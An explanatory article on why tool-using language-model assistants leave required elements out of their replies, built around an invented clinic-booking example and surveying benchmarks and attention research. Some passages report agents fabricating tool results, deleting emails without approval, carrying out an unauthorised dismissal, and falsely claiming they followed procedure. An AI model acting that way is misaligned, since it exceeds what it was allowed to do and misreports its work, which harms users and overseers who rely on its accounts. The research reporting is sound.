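# Why language-model assistants drop secondary instructions after a successful tool call

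## What the failure looks like, step by step

A tool-using assistant is a language model that can operate outside software, for example to book an appointment or issue a refund. Companies that deploy these assistants often give them standing rules about the reply, such as a disclaimer to include or a fixed line to close with. Sometimes the assistant completes the task correctly but leaves what the rule required out of its reply. In the forum thread *Gpt-4o-mini stops following instructions after a few turns*, a developer described an assistant built on an older, smaller OpenAI model. In later turns, it kept calling its search tools but stopped including what it found in its messages.

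Most of the relevant research is about instruction following more generally, under heavy workloads, in long conversations, or in agents that call many tools. No known study isolates the successful tool call as the cause. The assistant might have left the same element out of its reply even if it had not called a tool.

### The tool loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, and other software carries it out. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. The harness first sends the model the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each available tool and the user's message. If the job needs a tool, the model answers with a tool call, which names an operation and supplies its arguments. The harness runs the operation and collects the tool result,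 which is the text the outside software returns.

Then the harness sends a second request containing the original messages, the model's tool call and the tool result. If the model responds with another tool call, the harness repeats the process. Otherwise the model writes the final response, which the user receives.

The model's context is everything it can read at a given step. It grows with every pass because the harness resends the old material along with the new. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide says that tool descriptions go into the system message and count against the context limit. A two-line rule about the reply may therefore share the system message with a lot of text about tools.

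The harness continues or stops depending on a label attached to each response. In Anthropic's interface, the label is "tool_use" when the model has called a tool and "end_turn" when it has finished. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the same loop and lists the end-of-turn flag among the things the model generates, so the model generates the end of its reply just as it generates the words.

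### A clinic booking, message by message

In this invented example, a clinic runs an assistant whose only tool books appointments. The system prompt describes the job and adds a rule that every booking reply must end with the sentence "To cancel, call us at least 24 hours ahead" and the booking's reference number. The messages follow the pattern of Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial in which a short program schedules a meeting.

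A patient asks to see the doctor on Tuesday at 3. The harness sends the model a first request containing the system prompt, the description of the booking tool and the patient's message. The model returns a tool call with the day and the time. It has broken no rule so far, because a tool call is not a booking reply and the reference number does not exist yet.

The clinic's booking software makes the appointment and returns a short record with the status "created" and the reference number C-4471. The harness adds the tool call and this record to the earlier messages and sends everything back as the second request. The context now contains everything the model needs to comply. The wording of the notice is in the system prompt, near the beginning, and the reference number is in the tool result, at the end.

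The model writes "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3." and ends its turn.

The model should have written the cancellation sentence and the number next, but it produced the end-of-turn flag instead. What it wrote is true, and the appointment is in the diary. If the clinic judges its assistant by counting correct bookings, it will count this one as a success. The patient has never seen the system prompt, so they have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

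### The terms, applied to the clinic

The clinic's rule is a secondary instruction, a standing requirement on the form or content of the reply that is separate from the task itself. One way to recognise such an instruction is to check whether the task stays the same without it. Without the clinic's rule, booking the patient for Tuesday at 3 would still be the right thing to do. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test to define "side constraints". Its definition covers only instructions from the user, so it would exclude the clinic's system prompt, but it also includes rules about actions, such as showing a draft before sending an email.

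An omission is a final response that lacks at least one element required by a secondary instruction. The clinic's reply lacks two such elements.

A rule to produce something is a requirement, and a rule to avoid something is a prohibition. If the clinic had also told its assistant never to give medical advice, that would be a prohibition. A broken requirement is harder to notice than a broken prohibition because it leaves no offending words on the page. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) calls requirements "commission constraints" and prohibitions "omission constraints". A rule to end every response with a fixed audit tag is a commission constraint, and a ban on bullet points is an omission constraint. When Gamage reports falling "omission compliance", it means that the models are using forbidden formatting, not that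 they are leaving out required text.

The clinic's rule is also a terminal instruction, because it applies at the end of the reply. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) calls such rules "terminal constraints" and contrasts them with avoidance constraints, which apply to every word the model writes. A rule to begin each booking reply with the reference number would still be a requirement, but not a terminal one.

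Rules like the clinic's are easy to test with a checker, a program that decides by fixed rules whether a reply satisfies an instruction. The checker could search the reply for the cancellation sentence and compare the number in it with the one in the tool result. Mittal scores models with such checkers and reports a compliance rate, the share of responses that pass. The rate should count only replies to which the instruction applied. For example, it should exclude a reply to a patient who asks about opening hours, because that reply doesn't need a cancellation notice.

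### Failures that look the same to the patient

The patient sees one short sentence and cannot tell why the notice is missing. An engineer can usually tell if the harness logs each request as the model received it and each response as the model wrote it.

The second request may not have included the rule at all. OpenAI's interface lets a harness refer to an earlier response by its identifier instead of resending the messages. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for that interface, and *Prompt engineering* both warn that the earlier response's instructions do not carry over. If a harness supplies the clinic's rule only with the first request, the model will make a correct tool call and then write its final response without the rule in its context, which matches the clinic's symptoms exactly. Each response object in the log has a field for the instructions inserted into the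 context, and in this case that field will be empty on the second response.

Truncation can remove a rule from a long conversation. A deprecated OpenAI setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation when the input exceeds the context limit. Under the default setting, the request fails with an error instead, so the problem is visible. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT users may not know which parts of a long conversation the model can still access.

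Other systems replace old messages with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, prompted only to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the user's instruction and in 28 of the 75 where it did not. These proportions are rough, because the sessions came from 20 random seeds with five continuation prompts each. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with violations to 13. The fault in those 13 sessions is different, because the agent still had the instruction in its context when it broke it.

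That instruction was a prohibition, but instructions about how to work are also at risk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction drops instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than instructions about what to build. The clinic's rule would be safer than either if the harness resends the system prompt with each request and summarises only the conversation. In all these cases, the engineer can check by searching the last request for the text of the rule.

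A second possibility is that the booking failed and the model made up the result. "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3" would then be false, which is a worse fault than a missing notice. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,024 test items in which the model had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. In one, a query about an account balance returned a status of "ok" and a string of garbled characters. A fabricating model might state a balance of $4,182.30 instead of honestly reporting that the service had returned something unreadable.

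Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if it asserts a value that the tool result cannot support, or if it declines to answer and gives a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy. Under a typical deployment prompt, 14.10% of responses were dishonest on the 688 items where the tool's description covered the value in question. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported its failure. It was 0.0% when the result carried an error status. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, it ranged from 3.5% for results cut off before the value to 45.3% for redacted ones. The main experiment used simulated tools and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a smaller set of tests on three other models found effects in the same direction.

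The remedy tested was itself a secondary instruction: the model had to begin its reply with a line declaring whether the retrieval had succeeded. The dishonesty rate fell to 0.87%, but when the model omitted the line, it fabricated a value nearly half the time.

In the clinic example, a reply that leaves out the reference number is an omission only if the tool result confirmed the booking and included a usable number. If the reference field came back empty, the model does well to say so. If it quotes a number anyway, it has invented one, and a checker that looks only for something shaped like a reference number will pass the reply.

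Third, some other instruction may have outranked the rule. The *Model Spec* ranks system messages, which come from OpenAI, above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Between two instructions of equal rank, the later one prevails. Tool results have no authority of their own. If the clinic's harness adds a later developer message limiting replies by text message to one short sentence, the assistant is right to leave out the notice, and the clinic needs to resolve the conflict between its instructions. If the patient asked for a short answer with no small print, the clinic's rule still applies under this ranking, and omitting the notice is a failure.

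To tell these cases apart, the engineer reads the context for a conflicting instruction and checks who issued it and when. This check can miss a conflict, because developers may not know about every system message that OpenAI inserts. The assistant's silence is another clue. Under the *Model Spec*, a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so, but the clinic's assistant left out the notice without mentioning it.

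The last possibility is that the model wrote the notice but the harness didn't display it. A response can contain several blocks of text, and some programs display only the first. In the scheduling tutorial, the Python version of the program prints only the first text block, while the TypeScript version prints them all. If the confirmation were in one block and the notice in the next, the Python version would show only "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3." A notice can also disappear if the model writes it alongside the tool call, in a message that the harness does not show to the user. Comparing the raw responses with what the patient saw would reveal either fault.

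The same comparison should include the label for why the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "max_tokens" for a response that hit its length limit and "stop_sequence" for one that reached a stopping string set by the developer. Either can cut a reply short just before its closing line. "end_turn" means the model finished on its own, which it occasionally does after a tool result without writing any text.

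### Four candidate explanations

Suppose the log rules all of this out. The rule was in the second request, the tool result included the reference number, no other instruction conflicted, and the raw response stopped at "Tuesday at 3." with the label "end_turn". There are four possible explanations for what the model did, and more than one could apply to the same reply.

The rule may lose influence as the context grows, because it gets a smaller share of the model's attention. The model may omit a step due only at the end of a reply when it has to complete a demanding task first. It may treat the successful tool result as the end of the whole job and stop there. Or the instruction may have been unclear from the start, or one of several that the model had to follow in the same reply.

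## How often agents miss required elements in benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a method for scoring the results. No known benchmark measures exactly how often an assistant leaves a required element out of its reply after a successful tool call, but five recent ones come close enough to be useful. When each rule is scored separately, the best models break between one rule in seven and two in five. Under strict scoring, where one broken rule fails the whole task, the best score is 36.2%.

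Many of the rules behind these figures don't concern the final response. For example, some limit how often the model may call a tool, and others set conventions for writing code. The figures therefore indicate how reliably agents follow standing rules in general, and only some of the results are relevant to text missing from the final response.

### Scores for single rules

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from public code repositories and ten from industrial systems. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and human annotators rewrote them. Each of the 707 test items combines a system prompt with a request. The items average 1,723 words and about 12 rules. The model being tested writes a single response, and then a program, a second language model or both check whether it satisfied each rule.

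The best model, o1-mini, satisfied 59.8% of the rules. GPT-4o satisfied 58.5%, although it had scored 87.0% on IFEval, an older benchmark with much shorter prompts and one or two rules in each. These models are now old, and the test doesn't run any tools, so the models never respond to a successful tool result. The study is a starting point for the later ones, but its percentages are weak evidence of how current assistants perform.

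One of its results bears on the clinic, whose rule is conditional because it applies only to booking replies. Models did badly on conditional rules. For example, o1-mini followed 37.5% of them, compared with 59.8% of rules stated plainly and without a condition. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the condition so that the rule always applied, and ran the models again. If a model now complied, they concluded that it had misjudged whether the condition held. This accounted for more than 30% of the failures. In the other cases, the model still broke the rule. An assistant could thus omit the clinic's notice because it failed to recognise "Done, you're booked" as a booking reply, or it could recognise the reply and still leave the notice out.

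Later benchmarks test agents that carry out tasks. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in three coding-agent harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Its 217 tasks contain rules from system prompts, tool descriptions, project files and several other sources. GPT-5.1 attempted each task 16 times, then drafted yes-or-no checks from the records of those attempts, and people and models reviewed the checks together. There are 7,098 checks, about 33 per task, and the models passed between 79.75% and 85.64% of them.

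Three language models judged whether each run passed each check. Scores varied by judge, but no evaluated model's rank changed by more than one place. The checks cover the whole run, including tool calls and intermediate messages, so a line missing from the final message would be one of many possible failures.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) also tested coding agents and reports the results by type of rule. Twelve models each attempted 60 tasks three times. Each task includes 25 to 35 rules, spread over the places where a deployed agent finds its instructions. The benchmark scores only the rules that the agent has an occasion to follow, between 10 and 27 per task, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts. Accuracy ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, and every model did worse on rules that oppose its default behaviour.

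Output-control rules had the lowest score of any family, at 70.9%, while rules that set numerical limits had the highest, at 82.6%. Output control came last for 11 of the 12 models, and no model scored above 79% on it. A required closing notice would probably belong to this family. But the family includes both rules to produce something and rules to avoid something, so its 29.1% failure rate isn't an omission rate. The result still suggests that agents break rules about what they write at least as often as rules about how they work.

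### Requirements and prohibitions

Huang and colleagues also sorted the 8,440 failures by whether the agent did too little (skipped a required action or fell below a minimum) or too much (did something forbidden or exceeded a maximum). In 77.1% of the failures, the agent did too little.

That figure makes agents look far more prone to leaving things out than to overstepping, mostly because the benchmark contains more requirements than prohibitions. Rules that required something produced 27,306 verdicts, and rules that forbade or capped something produced 8,443. Agents failed requirements 23.8% of the time and prohibitions 20.8% of the time. If they had failed both at 20.8%, requirements would still have made up about 75% of all failures.

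The same thing will happen in any deployment whose rules are mostly requirements. If the clinic's system prompt contains many more "always include" rules than prohibitions, an engineer reading the complaints will find more missing notices than forbidden medical advice. To find out whether the model is worse at one kind of rule, the engineer has to compare compliance rates for the two kinds.

The 23.8% also includes failed requirements that are not omissions in the sense used here. It counts agents that never check their code after writing it, which fails a requirement about the work, as well as agents that check the code but leave out a required summary, which is an omission.

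The three-point gap between requirements and prohibitions is also small compared with the uncertainty in the grading. GPT-5.2 contributed to about 87% of the verdicts. To test how much the choice of judge mattered, Huang and colleagues had a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, regrade a sample of 200 verdicts. Both judges returned a usable verdict in 116 cases and agreed in 62.1% of those. Two judges that usually give a pass will often agree by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The result was 0.163. Changing the judge lowered one model's pass rate by 40 points and raised those of two others by 33.

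The automatic system's agreement with human graders was better but still moderate, at 69.0% (kappa 0.515) in an earlier audit of 919 verdicts. The audited version used five votes per verdict instead of the final version's three, so the audit supports the general method but not the published verdicts themselves.

When the same model attempted the same task three times, its accuracy varied by 15.6 points on average, more than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst models overall. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the order of closely ranked models as unsettled. They put more weight on patterns that hold across nearly all the models, such as the low score for output control. The absolute scores depend on the judge and on the choice of tasks. The researchers kept 60 of 80 candidate tasks, partly because those 60 separated the models well.

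A program can check a rule like the clinic's by searching for a fixed sentence, which would avoid most of this trouble. In this benchmark, simple pattern searches decided 8.8% of the verdicts. Agents passed 86.1% of these checks, compared with 72.6% of the checks left entirely to the judge. The two groups contain different rules, so the difference could come from the rules or from how strict the judge is.

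### What goes missing from the final response

The closest match to the clinic's failure is in *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In its 200 test cases, the model has to answer a question by calling tools while following an average of seven kinds of rule at once. Some rules limit the number of tool calls or fix their order, and others define a valid call. The rest cover the length, format and content of the final response. A content rule requires the response to include something specific, such as an identifier or a keyword, just as the clinic's rule requires the reference number.

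In one case the model has to work out whether a certain monument is older than the telephone. It must identify a philosopher from his best-known allegory, then follow a trail of political movements and reformers to the monument, using a different tool for each step. The system prompt also requires the final answer to end with a full stop, a minor instruction that the model must follow after a long series of successful tool calls.

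A program checks every step of the run. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a case only if it answers correctly and breaks no rules along the way. GPT-5.2 did best of the nine models, passing 18.17% of cases. Its failures include wrong answers as well as broken rules. Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83%.

The models most often violated limits on resources, such as the number of tool calls, and rules for the final response. In the final response, they mainly got the content wrong. Ye and colleagues attribute this largely to the models summarising what the tools had returned and omitting elements that the prompt explicitly required. The reply "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3" fits that description because it summarises the booking record and leaves out the reference number.

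This describes what the failures had in common but doesn't establish that the tool results caused them. To test that, the researchers would have needed to give the models the same content rules with the same information already in the prompt and no tool to call. The models might still have dropped the same elements. The program also reports errors to the model and lets it try again, with mixed success, so some of these omissions would never have reached a user.

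Grading with programs avoids disagreement between judges, but the programs can be wrong. Human reviewers had to correct the checking code in 54 of the 200 cases. One draft checker, meant to confirm that a response used Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, required a heading, a list and emphasised words, although any one of these would have been enough. Uncorrected errors like this make a benchmark count omissions that never happened.

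Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), in *HANDBOOK.md*, tested office work under much longer instructions. Each of the 65 tasks takes place in a fictional company with its own files, email, chat and, in most cases, a calendar. The request is short and ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread messages. The rules are in a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, which the researchers altered for every task so that a model could not rely on a version it had seen before. Runs averaged about 30 tool calls.

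Programs do all the grading, using 824 criteria. Of these, 592 check that something required happened, and 232 check that something forbidden did not. In one task, the agent must schedule exit interviews for departing university staff. The calendar starts with 283 events and three people need an interview, so the agent fails the task unless the calendar ends with exactly 286.

These programs check the company's files and the state of its services, but not the agent's final message to the user. If the handbook required a certain line in an email to an insurer, a criterion could detect its absence, but omitting the same line from the final message wouldn't affect the score. The benchmark measures whether agents do everything a long document requires. Failing to do so is analogous to the omission defined above, but the benchmark doesn't measure that omission directly.

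Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting was the best configuration on the July 2026 leaderboard, meeting every criterion in 36.2% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best from another developer, at 23.5%. The top score in June was 21.9%, so the July figures are a poor guide to models released since.

Many of the failures were bad decisions rather than forgotten details. In one personnel task, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee at once. The handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and the vice-president is not one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for written authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

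Panavas and colleagues read the failed runs and found that nearly every one ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. In a pharmacy task, the handbook forbade submitting a request to an insurer if the patient's lab result was more than six months old. The result was one day too old, and the file name included the result's date. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file and reported that it had handled the case strictly according to procedure.

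The clinic's assistant made no false claim of this kind. But given this finding, if the clinic asked it to confirm at the end of each booking that it had followed all the rules, a "yes" would be weak evidence that the patient had received the notice.

More reasoning before the answer didn't reliably improve scores in either benchmark. In the office tasks, the higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by three points, made no difference to GPT-5.5's and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did better with reasoning mode on, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 10.67% to 7.67%. If omissions came simply from too little deliberation, the gains should have been more consistent.

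### Why strict scores are so much lower

The table shows the best score for single rules next to the best strict score. A dash means the score is not among the benchmark's main results. The two scores in the same row can come from different models, as they do for AGENTIF.

| Benchmark | Rules or checks per task | Best score per rule | Best strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTIF, Qi and colleagues | 11.9 on average | 59.8% | 27.2% |
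| OctoBench, Ding and colleagues | 32.7 on average | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues | 10 to 27 | 85.9% | – |
| HANDBOOK.md, Panavas and colleagues | 12.7 on average | – | 36.2% |
| CCTU, Ye and colleagues | 7 kinds on average | – | 18.2%, counting only correct answers |

Multiplying the success rates for individual rules explains much of the drop. Suppose the clinic's system prompt contains twelve rules, and the assistant follows each one in 95% of replies, independently of the others. The chance that a reply follows all twelve is 0.95^12, or 54%. Nearly half of the replies would break at least one rule, even though the assistant would look dependable on any single rule. To get 95% of replies entirely right, it would have to follow each rule 99.6% of the time.

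The result depends heavily on the assumption that lapses are independent. With the same twelve rules at 95% each, the share of faultless replies could range from 40%, if no reply contained more than one lapse, to 95%, if all the lapses fell in the same few replies.

The benchmark results suggest that lapses cluster in some tasks. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.64% of checks, with about 33 checks per task. If lapses were independent, the model would have passed every check in 0.6% of tasks, but it did so in 28.11%. Some of the difference arises because not every check applies in every run, but independent lapses would give a figure as high as 28% only if about eight checks applied to each task. Results from Qi and colleagues show a similar pattern. In their tests, o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of rules. With twelve independent rules at that rate, it would have satisfied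 every rule in 0.2% of items, but it did so in 26.9%.

One reason is that a single fault can break several rules. Huang and colleagues describe runs in which the agent left out one required item and therefore failed every rule about it. They count such a cascade as one failure so that it doesn't distort the totals. Similarly, in the clinic's reply, the model ended its turn early and so left out both the cancellation sentence and the reference number. A checker that scored them separately would record two failures with a single cause.

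Lapses can also look clustered because tasks differ in difficulty. If some are easy and others hard, faultless runs will be concentrated in the easy ones, even if the lapses within each task are independent. The published averages can't distinguish this from cascades, but they can show how little the pass rate for individual checks reveals about the share of tasks completed without a fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 81% of checks in both Claude Code and Kilo, yet Ding and colleagues found that it completed 16.71% of tasks without a fault in Claude Code and 4.44% in Kilo.

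Panavas and colleagues also tried a measure that allows one missed criterion per trial, which roughly doubled the leading scores on the June leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rose from 21.9% to about 46%, so it missed exactly one criterion in roughly a quarter of its trials. GPT-5.5 started at nearly the same score, 21.5%, but rose only to about 32%. If every task had 12.7 equally difficult criteria and the misses were independent, both models would have reached about 57%. Both fell short, GPT-5.5 by a wide margin, which means that its failed trials more often contained several misses.

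Whether a single miss is acceptable depends on what the agent missed. The researchers point out that the missed criterion was often a control, such as an approval the agent should have obtained. Secondary instructions also vary in importance. A clinic might not mind a missing greeting, but a patient who isn't told about the 24-hour limit may end up paying for a missed appointment.

Strict scores also fell as instructions or runs got longer. Qi and colleagues found that almost no response satisfied every rule when instructions exceeded 6,000 words. Ding and colleagues found that strict scores generally declined as runs took more turns, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the exception. Longer instructions tend to contain more rules, which gives a model more chances to fail even if it follows each rule as reliably as before. Lower scores alone therefore don't show that models lose track of rules in a long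 context.

Averages also hide differences between rules. Suppose the assistant follows eleven of the clinic's twelve rules 99% of the time and the twelfth, the closing notice, 51% of the time. The average is still 95%, but if lapses are independent, only 46% of replies would now follow every rule, and about half of patients wouldn't see the notice. Some rules are in fact harder to follow than others. Huang and colleagues compared each model's pass rates, rule by rule, with the average for all twelve models and found a mean correlation of 0.80, so the models largely struggled with the same rules. The clinic therefore can't infer from a benchmark average how often its assistant will include the closing notice, and would have to measure that in its own booking replies.

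## Explanation one: the instruction loses influence as the context grows

A language model has a fixed amount of attention to divide across its context. Every tool description and result adds text that takes up some of it, so the clinic's rule about the closing notice may get a smaller share on each pass through the tool loop. On this explanation, the rule is still in the context when the model writes "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3.", but it has too little weight to affect what comes next.

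Some work takes this for granted. *StateGate* (2026), which presents a method for improving agents' prompts, formally assumes that the chance of an agent acting on a statement never rises as the context grows, and approaches zero as the context grows without limit. That assumption isn't evidence, but researchers have tested the idea more directly.

### How a model divides its attention

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. It represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Attention adds information from the other tokens to the current token's vector.

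The model computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token in the context. It then multiplies the query by each key, number by number, adds up the products and divides by a constant. This gives each token a score, which is high when its key matches the query.

Next, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides by the total:

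weight of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The weights add up to 1. Suppose the context has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a fourth token with a score of 1 lowers the first token's weight to 53%, although the first token's score hasn't changed.

Each token has a value vector, which holds the information the token can pass on. The model multiplies each value vector by its token's attention weight and adds the results. A token with a weight of 1% contributes very little to that sum unless its value vector is unusually large.

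A model has dozens of layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own queries, keys and values. The clinic's rule therefore has a different attention share in each head, so no single figure describes the whole model.

### What tool text does to the rule's share

Suppose the rule takes up k tokens in a context of n tokens. Each of its tokens scores a points higher than the rest, which all score the same. Its attention share is then

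k·e^a / (k·e^a + n − k)

With k = 40 and a = 3, each token of the rule gets about 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. The table shows the rule's share as the context grows, and how large a must be to keep that share at its original 29%.

| Tokens in the context | Share with a = 3 | a needed to keep 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29.1% | 3.00 |
| 5,000 | 13.9% | 3.93 |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 4.63 |
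| 50,000 | 1.6% | 6.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 6.93 |

Between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, the rule loses about three-quarters of its share. To keep the share constant, *a* would have to rise by ln(9,960/1,960), or 1.63. After that, each doubling of the context would require a further rise of about 0.7.

Tools can easily add this much text. In Gamage's experiments, the tool descriptions averaged 482 tokens each, so 20 of them added nearly 10,000 tokens before the agent had done any work.

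The clinic's assistant has only one tool, and the booking record is short. If the tool call and its result add 60 ordinary tokens to a context of 2,000, the rule's share falls from 29.1% to 28.5%, which seems too small to matter. The drop could be much larger when the model writes a booking reply, because the record is probably the most relevant text in the context and its tokens could score as highly as the rule's. Sixty such tokens would reduce the rule's share to 20%, and a result of 1,000 would reduce it to 3.5%. This is the best argument for blaming the successful tool call, because the call puts the subject of the reply at the end of the context.

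These figures assume that a stays fixed, and it may not. A model can learn to produce queries that match an instruction more strongly when the instruction is due, and a rise of 1.63 is modest for a real model. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a small trained model and found that it was typically 17 to 18 points in the early layers. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether the dilution that the formula allows actually happens.

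### Drift in long conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed the attention-decay account in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's latest message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored how well the answer followed the system prompt.

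Across 200 conversations, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gradually stopped following its own system prompt and started following the other chatbot's. GPT-3.5 followed its own more consistently, but its score still dropped by 10%.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked how much attention the system prompt received in one head of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. The share hardly changed while the model was writing a reply, but it dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Under simple dilution, with attention spread evenly, the share would instead fall with every new token, whoever wrote it.

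To explain this loss of influence, they proved in a simplified model that the vectors of a chatbot's own words stay within the narrow range of directions that the system prompt's vectors occupy. Messages from the other party add new directions, which widen the range and draw attention away from the system prompt. A tool result also comes from outside the model, so by the same reasoning it might cause a sudden drop in attention to the system prompt. The study didn't include tools, so this is a guess.

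Li and colleagues say they found only that drift and attention decay occur together. The evidence for a link is weaker still because they measured drift in one model but plotted the attention of a single head in a different, smaller model.

They then tried to reverse the decay with a method they call split-softmax. It replaces the system prompt's share of attention, π, with π^s, where s is between 0 and 1, and scales down all the other tokens' weights so that the total is still 1. With s = 0.5, the 7.5% share in the table would become 27%, almost as high as it was at 2,000 tokens.

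Split-softmax made the 70-billion-parameter model follow its system prompt more reliably, which is some evidence that attention plays a causal role. It also lowered the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test, as did the two other remedies in the comparison. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did at least as well overall as either of them, but one of them, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, worked better late in the conversation.

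### A theorem about fading prompts

Xiang studied how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal state as more text follows it. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same text, and compared the model's internal vectors at each token of that text. Since the text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts.

The main result is a limit on that difference. For a model with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens, the difference after t further tokens is no greater than

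C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on t or P. The proof starts from dilution. If the attention scores stay within fixed limits, a prompt of fixed length must eventually get a shrinking share of a growing context.

The prompt can also act indirectly, because later tokens absorb information from it and pass that information to the tokens after them. Xiang calls this relay. Relay slows the decline and accounts for the logarithm in the formula, but the difference still shrinks towards zero because t grows faster than any power of log t.

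The theorem covers models that use softmax attention over the whole context, so it excludes those that attend only to a sliding window of recent text. It also assumes that certain internal vectors never come too close to zero before the model rescales them. Xiang checked this assumption on sample texts but did not prove it for all texts.

Even where these conditions hold, the theorem is of no practical use at ordinary context lengths. The limit is informative only when t is much larger than P multiplied by e to the power of the score gap. With a 40-token prompt and a gap of 17, that product is about a billion tokens, so the theorem rules nothing out for the clinic's 2,000-token context.

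In measurements of the trained models, the difference beyond the first layers shrank roughly in proportion to t^−0.55 to t^−0.7. At those rates, 20% to 28% of the difference remains when the text becomes ten times as long.

To test whether dilution was the cause, Xiang then added a bonus to the prompt's attention scores. The bonus grew with the logarithm of the context length, much like the rises in the last column of the table. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long passage just after the prompt. In the last layer of a 160-million-parameter model, the exponent was 0.65 without a bonus. A full bonus reduced it to 0.25 when applied to the prompt and 0.53 when applied to the control passage. A half-strength bonus reduced it to 0.48 for the prompt and 0.63 for the control.

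The prompt therefore lost influence much more slowly when the bonus restored the model's attention to it. The full bonus also made the model 16% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, while the half-strength bonus made it only 2.6% worse.

A model may still follow an instruction whose internal trace has faded, so Xiang also tested behaviour. Xiang told a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer only in French, then made it write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French was 31% without a bonus and 94% with the half-strength bonus.

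A larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, held eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English. It replied only in French in 78% of conversations without a bonus, and in 84% and 91% with two milder bonuses. Each group had only 32 conversations, so Xiang treats these differences as a trend.

A constant attention bonus worked about as well as one that grew with the context but had the same average size. Extra attention helped the models follow the instruction, but this doesn't show that they had failed to follow it because the context had grown, since extra attention might also help with an instruction that was weak from the start. It also made the larger model more likely to start discussing the instruction itself in long single replies.

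### Attention weight and influence

An instruction that gets a large share of attention doesn't necessarily have much influence. Xiang found that by the end of training, the attention weight on the prompt no longer predicted how quickly the prompt's trace faded. Part of the reason is that models put a lot of weight on a few tokens, called attention sinks, that carry no information specific to the prompt. The attention sink is usually the first token in the context.

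Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *SINKTRACK*, inserted information from the prompt into the first token's internal vector, because that token keeps its high weight throughout a reply. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a reading-comprehension test by 21.6%. The gain came from changing the information that a heavily weighted token carried, which its share of attention alone doesn't reveal. The tests covered questions about texts and images, so they don't show whether the method would stop a model from omitting a closing notice.

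More direct evidence comes from *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tests a training method of the same name. The method rewards a model for being useful to the user and penalises it if its average compliance with the system prompt falls below a set level. A second language model scored compliance from 0 to 1 on 200 test prompts, half of which contained a user request that conflicted with the system prompt. On that half, training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.56 to 0.70.

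Just before the reply began, the system prompt's share of attention was barely different in the two models, at 82.2% in the original and 82.7% in the trained one. That is a rise of about 0.03 in *a* in the formula above. Chen and colleagues measured only the heads that looked furthest back, so the share across the whole model was probably lower. They think the shift partly explains the improvement, but acknowledge that attention weights don't prove causation. The original model often failed to comply even though most of the attention in those heads already went to the system prompt, so a lack of attention is unlikely to be the reason.

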